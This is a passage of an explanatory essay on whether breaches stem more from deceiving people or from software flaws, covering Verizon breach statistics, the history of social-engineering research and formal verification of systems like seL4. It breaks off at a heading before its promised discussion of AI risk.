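# People and software flaws as causes of security breaches, and what they imply for AI risk

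## What counts as exploiting a person and what counts as exploiting software

An attacker who wants an organisation's data can target its software or its people. An *exploit* is a technique or program that uses a software flaw to make a system do something it should not. *Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something that helps the attacker. Since the 1970s, security specialists have argued that attackers get in by deceiving people more often than by breaking software, and that flawless code would not keep them out. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same argument to AI companies, because their employees could also give away secrets.

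A common view is that people are the weakest link in security. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), a guideline for recording incidents, includes the remark "Often the weakest element in cybersecurity!" in its entry for people.

How true that is depends on what one counts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) provides one much-cited count, covering more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from the year to October 2025. Analysts at Verizon, an American telecommunications company, pool case records from almost a hundred contributors. A *breach* here is an incident in which data has demonstrably reached someone not authorised to have it. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but usually not a breach. Exploits of software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, yet people figured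 in 62% of breaches. These two findings seem to conflict, but both can be right, as a single worked case shows.

### One breach, step by step

Suppose a caller rings the help desk of a firm with 200 employees. She gives the name of someone in accounts, says she is at an airport with a new phone, and asks for a new password before a payment deadline. The agent resets the password and reads it out. The caller now has a *credential*, a password, key or login token that proves to a computer who someone is. She uses it to log in through the firm's remote-access service and finds a file server with a well-known flaw. Four months ago, the manufacturer released a *patch*, an update that repairs the flaw, but the firm has not installed it. With an exploit that anyone can download, she takes control of the server and copies the customer files.

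Verizon's analysts code cases like this in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. The seven categories in VERIS's *Threat Actions* include social actions (deceiving or pressing a person), hacking (getting round a system's technical protections), misuse (abuse of access that the organisation granted) and error. Most incidents involve several actions. The invented breach comes out roughly like this:

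| Step | Code | Where it shows up in the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the help desk | Social action: pretexting | Initial access vector; human element |
| Login with the reset password | Hacking: use of stolen credentials | Credential abuse at any stage; human element |
| Attack on the file server | Hacking: exploit of a flaw | Exploits at any stage |
| Copying of the customer files | Loss of confidentiality | Makes the incident a breach |

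The *initial access vector* is the first step by which an attacker gets into an organisation's systems. This coding gives the breach only one, *pretexting*, which is social engineering built on an invented situation. *Phishing* is social engineering by a message that poses as a trusted sender. Verizon classes an attack as pretexting if the attacker converses with the victim, answering doubts as they come up, and as phishing if the attacker sends a message and waits for a click. Verizon therefore counts deceptive phone calls, which many people call voice phishing, as pretexting.

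Verizon uses *human element* for breaches in which a person's action, mistake or misused credentials played a part at any stage. The label excludes deliberate wrongdoing by staff. Help Net Security's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a news summary of an earlier edition, explains it as a person making an error or falling for social engineering, but the label is broader than that. DomainTools (2025), a company that contributes data to Verizon, reproduced the components for the 2025 edition: credential abuse at 32%, social actions at 23%, errors at 14% and interaction with malicious software at 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the 60% of breaches that involved the human element that year, because one breach can fall under more than one heading.

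Stolen passwords are the largest component of Verizon's count of breaches involving people, but they reveal the least about people's role. An attacker may get a password by deceiving an employee or by using malicious software to take it from a laptop, and Verizon's analysts often cannot tell which. In Verizon's 2026 figures, attackers manipulated a person directly in 21% of breaches and used exploits at some stage in 32%. So although people figure in most breaches by Verizon's definition, attackers deceive someone in only a minority of them.

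If the invented breach happened in reverse, the attacker would start with an exploit against the remote-access service, find an administrator's password stored on it, and use that password to log in elsewhere. The initial access vector would be an exploit, but the misused password would still put the case under the human element, so one breach would add to both headline figures. The share of breaches that begin with a given method can be much smaller than the share that involve it at any step. Credential abuse, for example, was the first step in 13% of breaches and appeared somewhere in 39%.

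The two headline percentages also have different denominators. When Verizon's analysts count initial access vectors, they exclude breaches that consist of an employee's error or misuse, since nobody had to break in. They include errors when they calculate the human element percentage. The "most common" vector is only the largest single category, so the ranking depends on how finely the categories are divided. In 2026 Verizon began listing pretexting as a separate vector, and without that change credential abuse would have been at 16%.

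Verizon's analysts record as "first" the earliest action they can establish, but the breach may have begun before that. If the caller had bought a password that somebody phished a year earlier, the record would probably start with the login and omit the deception. As of version 1.3.2, the maintainers of VERIS were still only considering a way to record the order of events. Verizon's analysts did reconstruct the order in *Unbroken chains*, where social actions seldom came last and malicious software seldom came first. Deception therefore tends to come early in a breach, in the part that investigators reach last. The records may therefore undercount deceived people as a first step, though these figures don't show by how much.

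### Three claims under one slogan

"People are the weakest link" can be a claim about how many breaches involve people, what resources attackers need, or which breaches would still happen if software were perfect. Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, the SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites human involvement in 68% of breaches to support its statement that people "represent the greatest risk to an organization". A share of breaches alone does not measure risk, or the resources attackers would have needed to get in another way.

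Read as a count, the slogan means that most breaches involve people. This is true of Verizon's sample as a whole but not of small and medium-sized businesses, where Verizon puts the human element at 45% of breaches.

Breach counts are only weak evidence for or against the claim that deceiving a person is the cheapest way in. In an appendix to the 2026 report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue points out that an attack enters Verizon's data only if it succeeds and someone notices it. Comparing costs would also require data on failures, such as how many help desks a caller tried before an agent gave in, and how many servers another attacker probed before finding one to exploit. Prices would be better evidence. Verizon has some from criminals who break into company networks and sell the access: around $700 for an ordinary account and around $1,300 for an administrator's. But buyers pay for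 a login however the seller got it, so these prices do not separate the cost of deception from the cost of exploits.

The claim about the remaining risk is that attackers could still get in through people even if the code were perfect. If the file server in the invented example had no flaw, the caller would still have the password and could still read whatever the employee in accounts can read. The reset tool worked correctly when it changed the password on an authorised agent's instruction. The claim could be true even if nine in ten breaches began with software exploits, so a rise in that share does not refute it.

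The claim is also more modest than it sounds. It leaves open how much would be left over, and the amount matters. One employee's account gave access only to that employee's files, and reaching everyone's required the flaw in the server. The claim also leaves room for making people harder to exploit. With a *phishing-resistant login*, the device checks the website's identity and the user has no secret to give away. A caller could still try to persuade the help desk to register her own device, but she would need a different lie.

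### Why one employee is enough

A common argument for the importance of people rests on numbers. Suppose each of n employees falls for a message with probability p, independently of the others. One employee resists with probability 1 − p, and all of them resist with probability (1 − p)^n. So the probability that at least one falls for it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 2% and n = 200, the probability is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. A p of 2% is plausible. In simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff, Verizon found a median success rate of 1.4% for email and about 2% for phone calls and text messages, although the second figure is based on only 35 campaigns. At 1.4%, the probability is still 94%. Making employees half as likely to fall for a message, so that p is 1%, only lowers the probability to 87%. To get it below 5%, each employee would have to fall for fewer than one message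 in 3,900.

The independence assumption leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Some messages fool more people than others, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. If half of all campaigns fool 4% of staff and the other half fool nobody, perhaps because a filter blocks them, the average is still 2%, but the chance that a given campaign fools someone falls to about 50%. Some people are also easier to fool than others, which raises the attacker's chance. If the same four employees out of 200 click on everything, the average is again 2%, but the attacker succeeds every time. Real offices presumably have some of both. The attacker can also try again, and even if half of all campaigns fool nobody, the chance of at least one success in five campaigns is 97%.

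The formula gives the probability of a click, but a breach requires further steps. The victim may close the page before typing a password, the login may require more than a password, or the account may give access to nothing of value. The same arithmetic also helps the defender, because the more people receive the email, the more likely it is that someone reports it. DomainTools cites a base rate of 5% for employees who report a phishing email. If 200 people receive one and each reports it independently at that rate, at least one report is almost certain, though it may come too late.

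The formula also applies to software. If a firm has 200 machines facing the internet, each with a 2% chance of carrying a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is the same 98%. An attacker who needs only one success benefits from having more targets of either kind. This is a reason not to rely on any defence that has to hold 200 times, but it does not show that employees are weaker than servers. If there is a difference, it is in the repair, because a patch works identically on every machine that receives it, while training works better on some employees than on others.

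### Unpatched servers and open databases

The firm in the hypothetical breach had four months to install a patch. Whether the breach counts as a failure of its software or of its people depends partly on the classification scheme, and different schemes give different answers.

VERIS defines an error as something done or left undone "incorrectly or inadvertently". This includes omissions, misconfigurations and programming errors, but not something deliberately left undone, even if that later proves unwise. An administrator who forgot to install a patch therefore made an error, while a manager who postponed it to keep the server running over the holidays did not. An investigator may be unable to tell which happened months later. The distinction would hardly matter in this case, because VERIS's *Response* advises leaving out an insider whose mistake only made someone else's attack possible.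 The record then lists the attacker as the only actor, and the forgotten patch goes into a text field for root causes. The Queensland Government's adaptation of VERIS for its own agencies defines actors more broadly, including people whose part was unintentional or only contributory, so the administrator could be listed too.

The classification of a breach involving a misconfigured database can depend on who finds the data first. Suppose an employee puts customer records on the internet and forgets to restrict access. If a security researcher finds them and tells the firm, Verizon's analysts record a breach by error, which counts towards the human element. Verizon's *Incident Classification Patterns* reserves the error pattern for unintentional actions that compromised data directly. If a criminal finds the records first and the firm learns of it, the VERIS guidance points to an outside attacker.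 Verizon's analysts acknowledge that they do not know how often people with worse intentions than the researcher have already copied such data.

Other schemes draw the boundary elsewhere. The Open Risk Manual's *Technical Error* has almost the same definition as VERIS but labels the fault technical. *Cause types*, another classification of incidents, lists misconfiguration as a human error but puts inadequate testing or approval of changes in a separate class of process failures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* notes that ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, does not cover unintentional errors. A count of causes based on ATT&CK alone would therefore omit them.

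Whether a breach counts as exploiting a person or exploiting software depends on how far back one traces the cause. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first use it, so nobody at the victim's firm neglected to install one. But a programmer wrote the flaw, and if programming errors count as human errors, then every exploit has a human cause and the distinction is useless.

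For the argument about flawless code, it is more useful to ask whether the attack would have worked on a program that did exactly what its makers intended than to ask who was at fault. The unpatched server then falls on the software side, because code without the flaw would not need a patch. The open database falls on the human side, because the program was following its settings when it gave anyone access. The test is less clear when the manufacturer chose those settings. If the database was open on arrival and the customer left it that way, VERIS does not classify this as an error, because its definition excludes what people leave undone "by default".

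## 1975 to 2002: security engineers turn their attention from ciphers to people

Designers and users have blamed each other for security mistakes for almost as long as people have shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), an early and influential text, took the users' side. It explained to engineers how a computer can keep its users out of files they have no right to see. Under the last of its design principles, "psychological acceptability", controls should be so easy to use that people apply them correctly out of habit. Controls should also match the user's own idea of what needs protecting, because people make mistakes when they have to translate that idea into very different technical terms.

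Saltzer and Schroeder offered this as advice to designers and gave no data on how often users' mistakes let attackers in. They covered only mechanisms inside the computer and left fences and other outside safeguards to others. More than 35 years later, the programmers' handbook *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security* reprinted the principle as still valid.

### Bank card fraud in Britain

Evidence about real failures was scarce because governments, the main users of cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers), kept their failures secret. Ross Anderson, a researcher at Cambridge University, therefore studied the next largest users, the banks. When customers complained of "phantom withdrawals" from cash machines, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. Many of these customers went to court in 1992, and their side hired Anderson as an expert.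 According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), the litigation involved 2,000 people, 13 banks and £2 million in refunds. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature.

In the common design, a bank calculated each customer's PIN from the account number, using a cipher and a secret key. Anyone who learned the key could work out every customer's PIN. Designers had prepared for thieves who could attack the cipher or the key with the skill of a government eavesdropping agency, but the thieves Anderson found used easier methods. One large British bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account. It took criminals fifteen years to notice that a thief could replace the account number on his own card with a stranger's, then use his own PIN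 to empty the stranger's account without breaking the cipher.

Anderson's 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that, of hundreds of documented cash machine failures, only two involved the kind of skilled attack that the designers had feared. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. A clerk in Hastings, for example, issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. At another bank, a manager abolished the rule that two people had to control unissued cards and PINs together, and losses rose tenfold.

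This is good evidence that ciphers were not the weak point, but much weaker evidence that attackers mostly deceive people. Program bugs are software faults, and dishonest clerks are insiders, whom Verizon's "human element" category would exclude. Some of Anderson's cases do involve deception, most clearly those with false terminals, which he called the fastest-growing method. In the United States, criminals built a vending machine that accepted any bank card and PIN, dispensed a packet of cigarettes and kept the data. But Anderson gave no figure for the share of all losses that involved deception.

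His sample also came largely from disputes, and his clients stood to gain if the banks were at fault. He did have some support from outside banking. At a 1993 workshop, a senior scientist at the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping agency, said that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. Outsiders could not check this because the agency's studies of threats were classified.

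### Twelve people and an encryption program

The bank staff Anderson described had mishandled equipment that was hard to use. Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar wanted to know whether ordinary people would do better with a security program whose interface was good by the usual standards. They chose PGP 5.0, which encrypts email. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that user, and a private key, which unscrambles it. The sender therefore needs the recipient's public key.

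For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve experienced email users, none of whom could describe the difference between the two kinds of key. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign, encrypt and email a secret itinerary to five colleagues. The experimenter answered email as the colleagues and told participants when something had gone wrong, but only four succeeded. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. One generated new keys for his colleagues. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that the program had encrypted it.

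Four of the twelve participants succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. This imprecision matters little because Whitten and Tygar were looking for severe problems and found many. The difficulty persisted after PGP 5.0. In a follow-up with a newer program, Mailvelope, nine pairs of participants failed, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of those pairs exchanged keys.

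The experiment had no attacker, so it could not show how often such mistakes lead to a breach. Most of the mistakes also exposed nothing, because they produced messages that nobody could open. Whitten and Tygar's general point, however, is that strong ciphers and bug-free programs do not protect people who forget to click the encrypt button.

### The weakest link

Kevin Mitnick had more direct experience of deceiving people. On 2 March 2000, six weeks after he left prison for computer and wire fraud, he testified before a committee of the U.S. Senate (2000). He described obtaining confidential records from the American tax and social security agencies without touching a computer. He first phoned employees to get the name of the computer system and the commands they used. Once he knew the jargon, he called other employees, posed as a colleague with computer trouble, and had them run the commands.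 Another time, he persuaded Motorola staff to send him the software for one of the company's phones during a 15-to-20-minute walk home.

Mitnick's (2000) written statement shows how a caller can defeat a login system that works as its makers intended. Motorola's staff logged in with a code that changed every 60 seconds. Each time Mitnick wanted to get in, he phoned the operations centre and asked for the current code. He also got a reluctant engineer to reveal his password by claiming to be looking at a form on which the engineer had already written it down, although no such form existed.

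Mitnick told the senators that companies wasted their money on firewalls and encryption, because these did nothing about "the weakest link in the security chain", the people who use and run the computers. His stories support the claim that attackers could get in through people even if the software were perfect, and they suggest that he found this easy. But they are one very practised attacker's account of his own successes, and he had been away from computers for five years. He also said that even his sophisticated techniques had depended on manufacturers shipping software with security flaws.

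Bruce Schneier used the same phrase, but he came to it as a cryptographer. He had once described mathematics as the great protector of secrets, and in the preface to *Secrets and Lies* (2000) he said he had written the book partly to correct that mistake. In the chapter *The Human Factor*, he asks the reader to imagine perfectly secure hardware, software and networks. He argues that the system would still have to deal with its users, and that this is the biggest risk of all.

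The thought experiment does not estimate the size of that risk, and real software in 2000 was far from secure. Schneier (2000), in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, offered a forecast instead. The first wave of attacks had targeted wires and machines, and the second had targeted software and protocols. He expected a third wave of "semantic" attacks, which exploit the meaning that people attach to what they read, to become more serious than either. His main example was a forged email to Internet Wire, a press release distributor, announcing that the head of the company Emulex had resigned. Internet Wire published the news without checking it, and Emulex's shares fell 61% before the hoax was discovered. Schneier noted that investors with automatic sell orders lost the most, and he thought that computers might be even easier to fool than people, since they cannot seek corroboration.

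The same essay contains his best-known line on the subject: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." He had no figures on either group, but his forecast held up well. In *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?*, Schneier (2003) described fake PayPal messages in his own inbox that asked for his password.

### Correcting the user or correcting the design

By then some researchers had already objected to how security departments talked about users. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Martina Angela Sasse became interested in the problem when the British telephone company BT, concerned about rising help desk costs, asked her to find out why its staff had so much trouble with passwords. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people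 at that company and at a construction firm, and sorted the answers into themes.

Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be much higher. Employees said the password rules led them to write passwords down. People who had to change a password every month on several systems could not remember the current one, so they wrote it down or chose something easy to guess. The technology company also issued individual passwords for teamwork, but its staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm, by contrast, had a departmental policy of group passwords even for personal email, which the staff rejected.

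Adams and Sasse concluded that people get round rules that do not fit their work, and then lose respect for the remaining rules. The security department sees the evasion as proof of carelessness and makes the rules stricter, so people evade them more. Sasse, Weirich and Brostoff (2001) therefore argued in *Transforming the “weakest link”* that blaming users for breaches does not make systems more secure, and that designers should deal with the causes of users' behaviour.

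The interviews are good evidence of how the rules felt to the people who had to follow them. They are less conclusive about causes, although Adams and Sasse wrote that they had clearly identified the causes. Employees who wrote down their passwords had an obvious reason to blame the policy. The study also had no comparison group working under easier rules, and Adams and Sasse did not examine whether any of the written-down passwords led to a breach.

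Nobody in this dispute denied that people play a part in security failures, but they disagreed about what to change. Mitnick considered comprehensive training the most effective remedy. He suggested showing employees a video of somebody being manipulated over the phone, so that they would think twice about the next call, and he wanted rewards and punishments for staff. According to a post on the Mitnick Security website, he was later Chief Hacking Officer of KnowBe4, a company that sells such training, which gave him a commercial interest in this view. Whitten and Tygar wanted better interfaces. They expected little from training, partly because nobody can make home users attend a course. Anderson compared approving the existing security products for ordinary companies to approving a Boeing 747 for beginners' flying lessons. He wanted governments to certify a product only if the manufacturer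 had shown that ordinary staff could install and run it.

The two camps overlapped more than their slogans suggest. Adams and Sasse also wanted companies to teach employees how attackers crack passwords and why the rules exist. Mitnick called companies' methods of verifying a caller's identity "the weak link", and companies can redesign those methods. The main disagreement is over whether training can work when employees' daily work teaches them the opposite habits. Mitnick pointed out that companies teach employees to be helpful, and he exploited that habit. If the real IT department regularly phones people to ask for their passwords, no course will enable them to recognise a fraudulent call. Trials from 2004 onwards tested both training and redesign.

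### Evidence for a claim about "most" failures

Whitten and Tygar open their paper by stating that user errors "cause or contribute to most computer security failures". Their only figure for this comes from a 1996 talk in which, by their account, the researcher Matt Bishop named configuration errors as the probable cause of more than 90% of failures. Even if he was right, the figure is little evidence about social engineering, because a configuration error is typically an administrator leaving a system exposed, which an attacker can exploit without deceiving anyone.

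Better data would have been hard to find. Whitten and Tygar knew of John Howard's thesis on incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to CERT, an American emergency response team for computer security. But Howard had focused more on types of attack than on what made them possible, and his cases came only from organisations sophisticated enough to report them. Anderson had hundreds of cases, but all from one industry.

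At the Senate hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman asked Mitnick whether he would guess that most hacking worked by manipulating employees. Mitnick said that most of his own had, but that most of the hacking "out there" exploited weaknesses in operating systems and applications, because anybody with a computer and a modem could download a ready-made exploit. This was only an informed guess, but Mitnick had more reason than any other witness to say the opposite. His answer is also compatible with Schneier's line about amateurs and professionals, because if amateurs attack machines and far outnumber professionals, most attacks are on machines.

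## 1970s to 2024: attempts to write software with no flaws to exploit

In 2000, Bruce Schneier asked his readers to imagine perfectly secure software, at a time when nobody could point to any. Researchers had been trying to produce it since the 1970s, as Klein recounts in *Correct OS kernel?*. They reasoned that a program is a mathematical object, so it should be possible to prove that it behaves correctly. Researchers have since done this for several small but important programs. However, each proof covers only certain code, relies on a written description of what that code should do, and assumes a certain kind of hardware; proved systems have failed because of each of these limits.

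### Why no program can check every other program

Mathematicians showed long ago that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it is secure. The argument starts from the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". Now suppose D receives its own text. If D stops, H's answer was "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H's answer was "stops". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

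In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as leaking a secret. For any program P, someone can write a second program that runs P sealed off, so that P cannot send anything out, and then publishes the password file. The second program leaks the passwords if and only if P stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program leaks would therefore solve the halting problem.

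Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state a machine can be in. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is always right. A checker that sometimes gives no answer, or that rejects some harmless programs, can still be useful. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, which is easier if its author wrote it with the proof in mind.

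### A password checker and its proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For example, a program might check passwords of eight lower-case letters by comparing a guess with the stored password one letter at a time, rejecting the guess at the first difference and accepting it if there is none. Its specification is that it accepts a guess if and only if the guess equals the stored password.

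There are 26^8 possible guesses, or about 209 billion. A proof can cover them all without testing each one, by using an *invariant*, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Here the invariant is that all the letters compared so far have matched. It is true at the start, when the program has not compared any. If the next letter matches, the invariant remains true. If the next letter differs, the program correctly rejects the guess. The program therefore reaches the end only if all eight letters match, as the specification requires.

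This program still leaks the password. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, because the program goes on to compare the second letter. An attacker who can measure the delay tries all 26 first letters, keeps the one that takes longest to fail and moves on to the second letter. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, although in practice the attacker would have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays.

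The proof is correct, but the specification covers only which guesses the program accepts, not how long it takes to reject the others. A programmer could make the program compare all eight letters every time and add that requirement to the specification, but only if someone thinks of the timing problem first.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, the core, or *kernel*, of an operating system. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo the protection of every other program on the machine. seL4's designers kept it very small and left everything they could, such as device control, to ordinary programs outside it. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 in assembly code, which consists of direct instructions to the processor.

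They proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows. They defined a relation R that links states of the specification to states of the C program. Suppose that R links a specification state σ to a program state s, and that the program can move from s to s′. They had to show that the specification allows a move from σ to some state σ′ that R links to s′. If this holds for every move, and the program and specification start in linked states, the program can never do anything the specification rules out. Their model lets the other programs on the machine do anything, so the proof also covers malicious ones.

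The seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It was 200,000 lines long, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated at 3,500 printed pages. Without the reusable work, the proof took 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of C. At that rate, a proof for a program of ten million lines, which is smaller than a desktop operating system, would take almost 15,000 person-years. That estimate may be too low, because an invariant has to hold throughout the program, and any added code could break it.

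Verification also found 144 defects in the C code that ordinary use had missed. Before verification began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16.

In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates C into instructions for the processor) were all correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiler's output, so for some versions of seL4 it no longer depends on the compiler being correct. The other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty driver for one could overwrite the kernel.

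The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found verified code that departs from its specification. In the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. Comparing these two kinds of code is fairer than comparing seL4 with another organization's product, because both come from the same project and have been used in the same way. This comparison does not test whether the specification describes what users want.

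Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, proved that CompCert, a compiler for C, produces instructions that behave as the original program does. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. This was much less work than the seL4 kernel, partly because specifying that a translation means the same as the original takes far less text than describing everything a kernel does.

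The programming-language researcher John Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug. Regehr reported 325 bugs across the compilers he tested. CompCert had some too, but they were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the description of the hardware. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of translation in every other compiler, but found none there in CompCert after six years of processor time.

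Few programs have been formally verified. Fisher and colleagues list eight verified systems. The four with separate counts of code and proof needed between about nine and a hundred lines of proof for each line of code. In 2017, before AI systems could write such proofs, Fisher and colleagues wrote that verifying all software in full was well beyond capabilities at the time and would probably remain so. They recommended verifying the parts everything else depends on, such as kernels, compilers and encryption. Six years later, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still found considerable disagreement about how practical the method was.

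### Attack tests on a quadcopter and a helicopter

A person trying to break in can find flaws that random test programs miss. DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid people to attack vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017 and used formal methods to protect them. An attack team led by the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory first examined the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

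The defending researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved narrower properties than the full correctness that Klein and colleagues had proved for seL4's C code. The new software could not misuse its memory in the ways that attackers commonly exploit, it would discard any message that was badly formed or lacked valid credentials, and it would eventually act on every other message. The attack team had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter over its wireless connection.

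In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the onboard computers in two. One half ran the critical software, and the other ran ordinary Linux with a camera program. The attack team received full administrator rights in the Linux half, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera program but could not get out of that half or affect the flight. The results were the same on Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the attack with the helicopter in the air and two test pilots on board.

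According to DARPA's page, nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attack team's final report from Draper Laboratory, credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also records that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, because of an early decision to leave much of communications security out of the programme. Others arose when non-experts used the verification tools in ways that the proofs did not cover.

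The attackers knew more about their target than real attackers usually would, so their failure is strong evidence that the proved properties held. It is not evidence about physical access or attacks on the hardware, which the rules prohibited, or about deceiving the vehicle's operator, since the task was to disrupt the vehicle wirelessly.

### Wrong specifications

Draper Laboratory's list also includes vehicles whose specifications did not match what people wanted from them. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its specification relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. A proof cannot reveal such an error, because it shows only that the program meets its specification.

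Klein and colleagues accept that, as a cynic might say, their proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third the length of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors, although somebody still has to read the specification and know what to look for.

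Even experts can find it hard to understand exactly what has been proved. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. A web search found more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people discover when they make a claim.

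### Unproved code around the proof

A verified program still has to exchange data with a network, a disk and an operating system, and the code that handles this exchange is often unverified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of the same data on several computers, which is hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

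Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's omitted the guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
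| The verified protocols | 0 | |

An attacker could have exploited one of the bugs in the connecting code. Verdi's unverified code passed requests along as lines of text, so a client could put a line break and a second command inside a record's name, and the server would also run the second command. Later requests then returned the wrong data.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to keep their copies consistent. They found none, although well-established unverified systems have many. So the proofs worked where they applied. The three systems were research prototypes, and a commercial team might have tested the connecting code more thoroughly. That code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing it would have been manageable, and a tool that Fonseca and colleagues built to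 test it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Problems can also arise between two parts that both have proofs. This happened with WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack on it called KRACK. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), an essay by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains how the attack worked despite the proofs.

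When a phone joins a network, it and the access point agree on a key by exchanging four messages, called the handshake. A 2005 proof showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. The phone then numbers each packet of data and encrypts it by combining its contents with a stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and the number. Other proofs showed that this encryption is secure as long as no number is used twice with the same key.

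In KRACK, an attacker blocks the phone's reply to the third message, so the access point sends that message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet numbering from zero, which makes it reuse the same stream of bits. If the phone encrypts two messages, m₁ and m₂, with the same stream k, the attacker sees m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ is the operation that combines a message with the stream. Combining these two results cancels out k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so an attacker who can guess one message can work out the other.

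The encryption proofs assumed that packet numbers never repeat, but the handshake proof did not guarantee this. According to Green, people had examined both parts closely but apparently not together. He also blames the standards body, whose documents were hard for outside researchers to get and contained no formal description of the handshake. A proof covering both parts could have dealt with the problem. A later formal model of the two together reproduced the attack, and proofs using that model showed that certain repairs keep the key secret.

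### Hardware that behaves differently from the model

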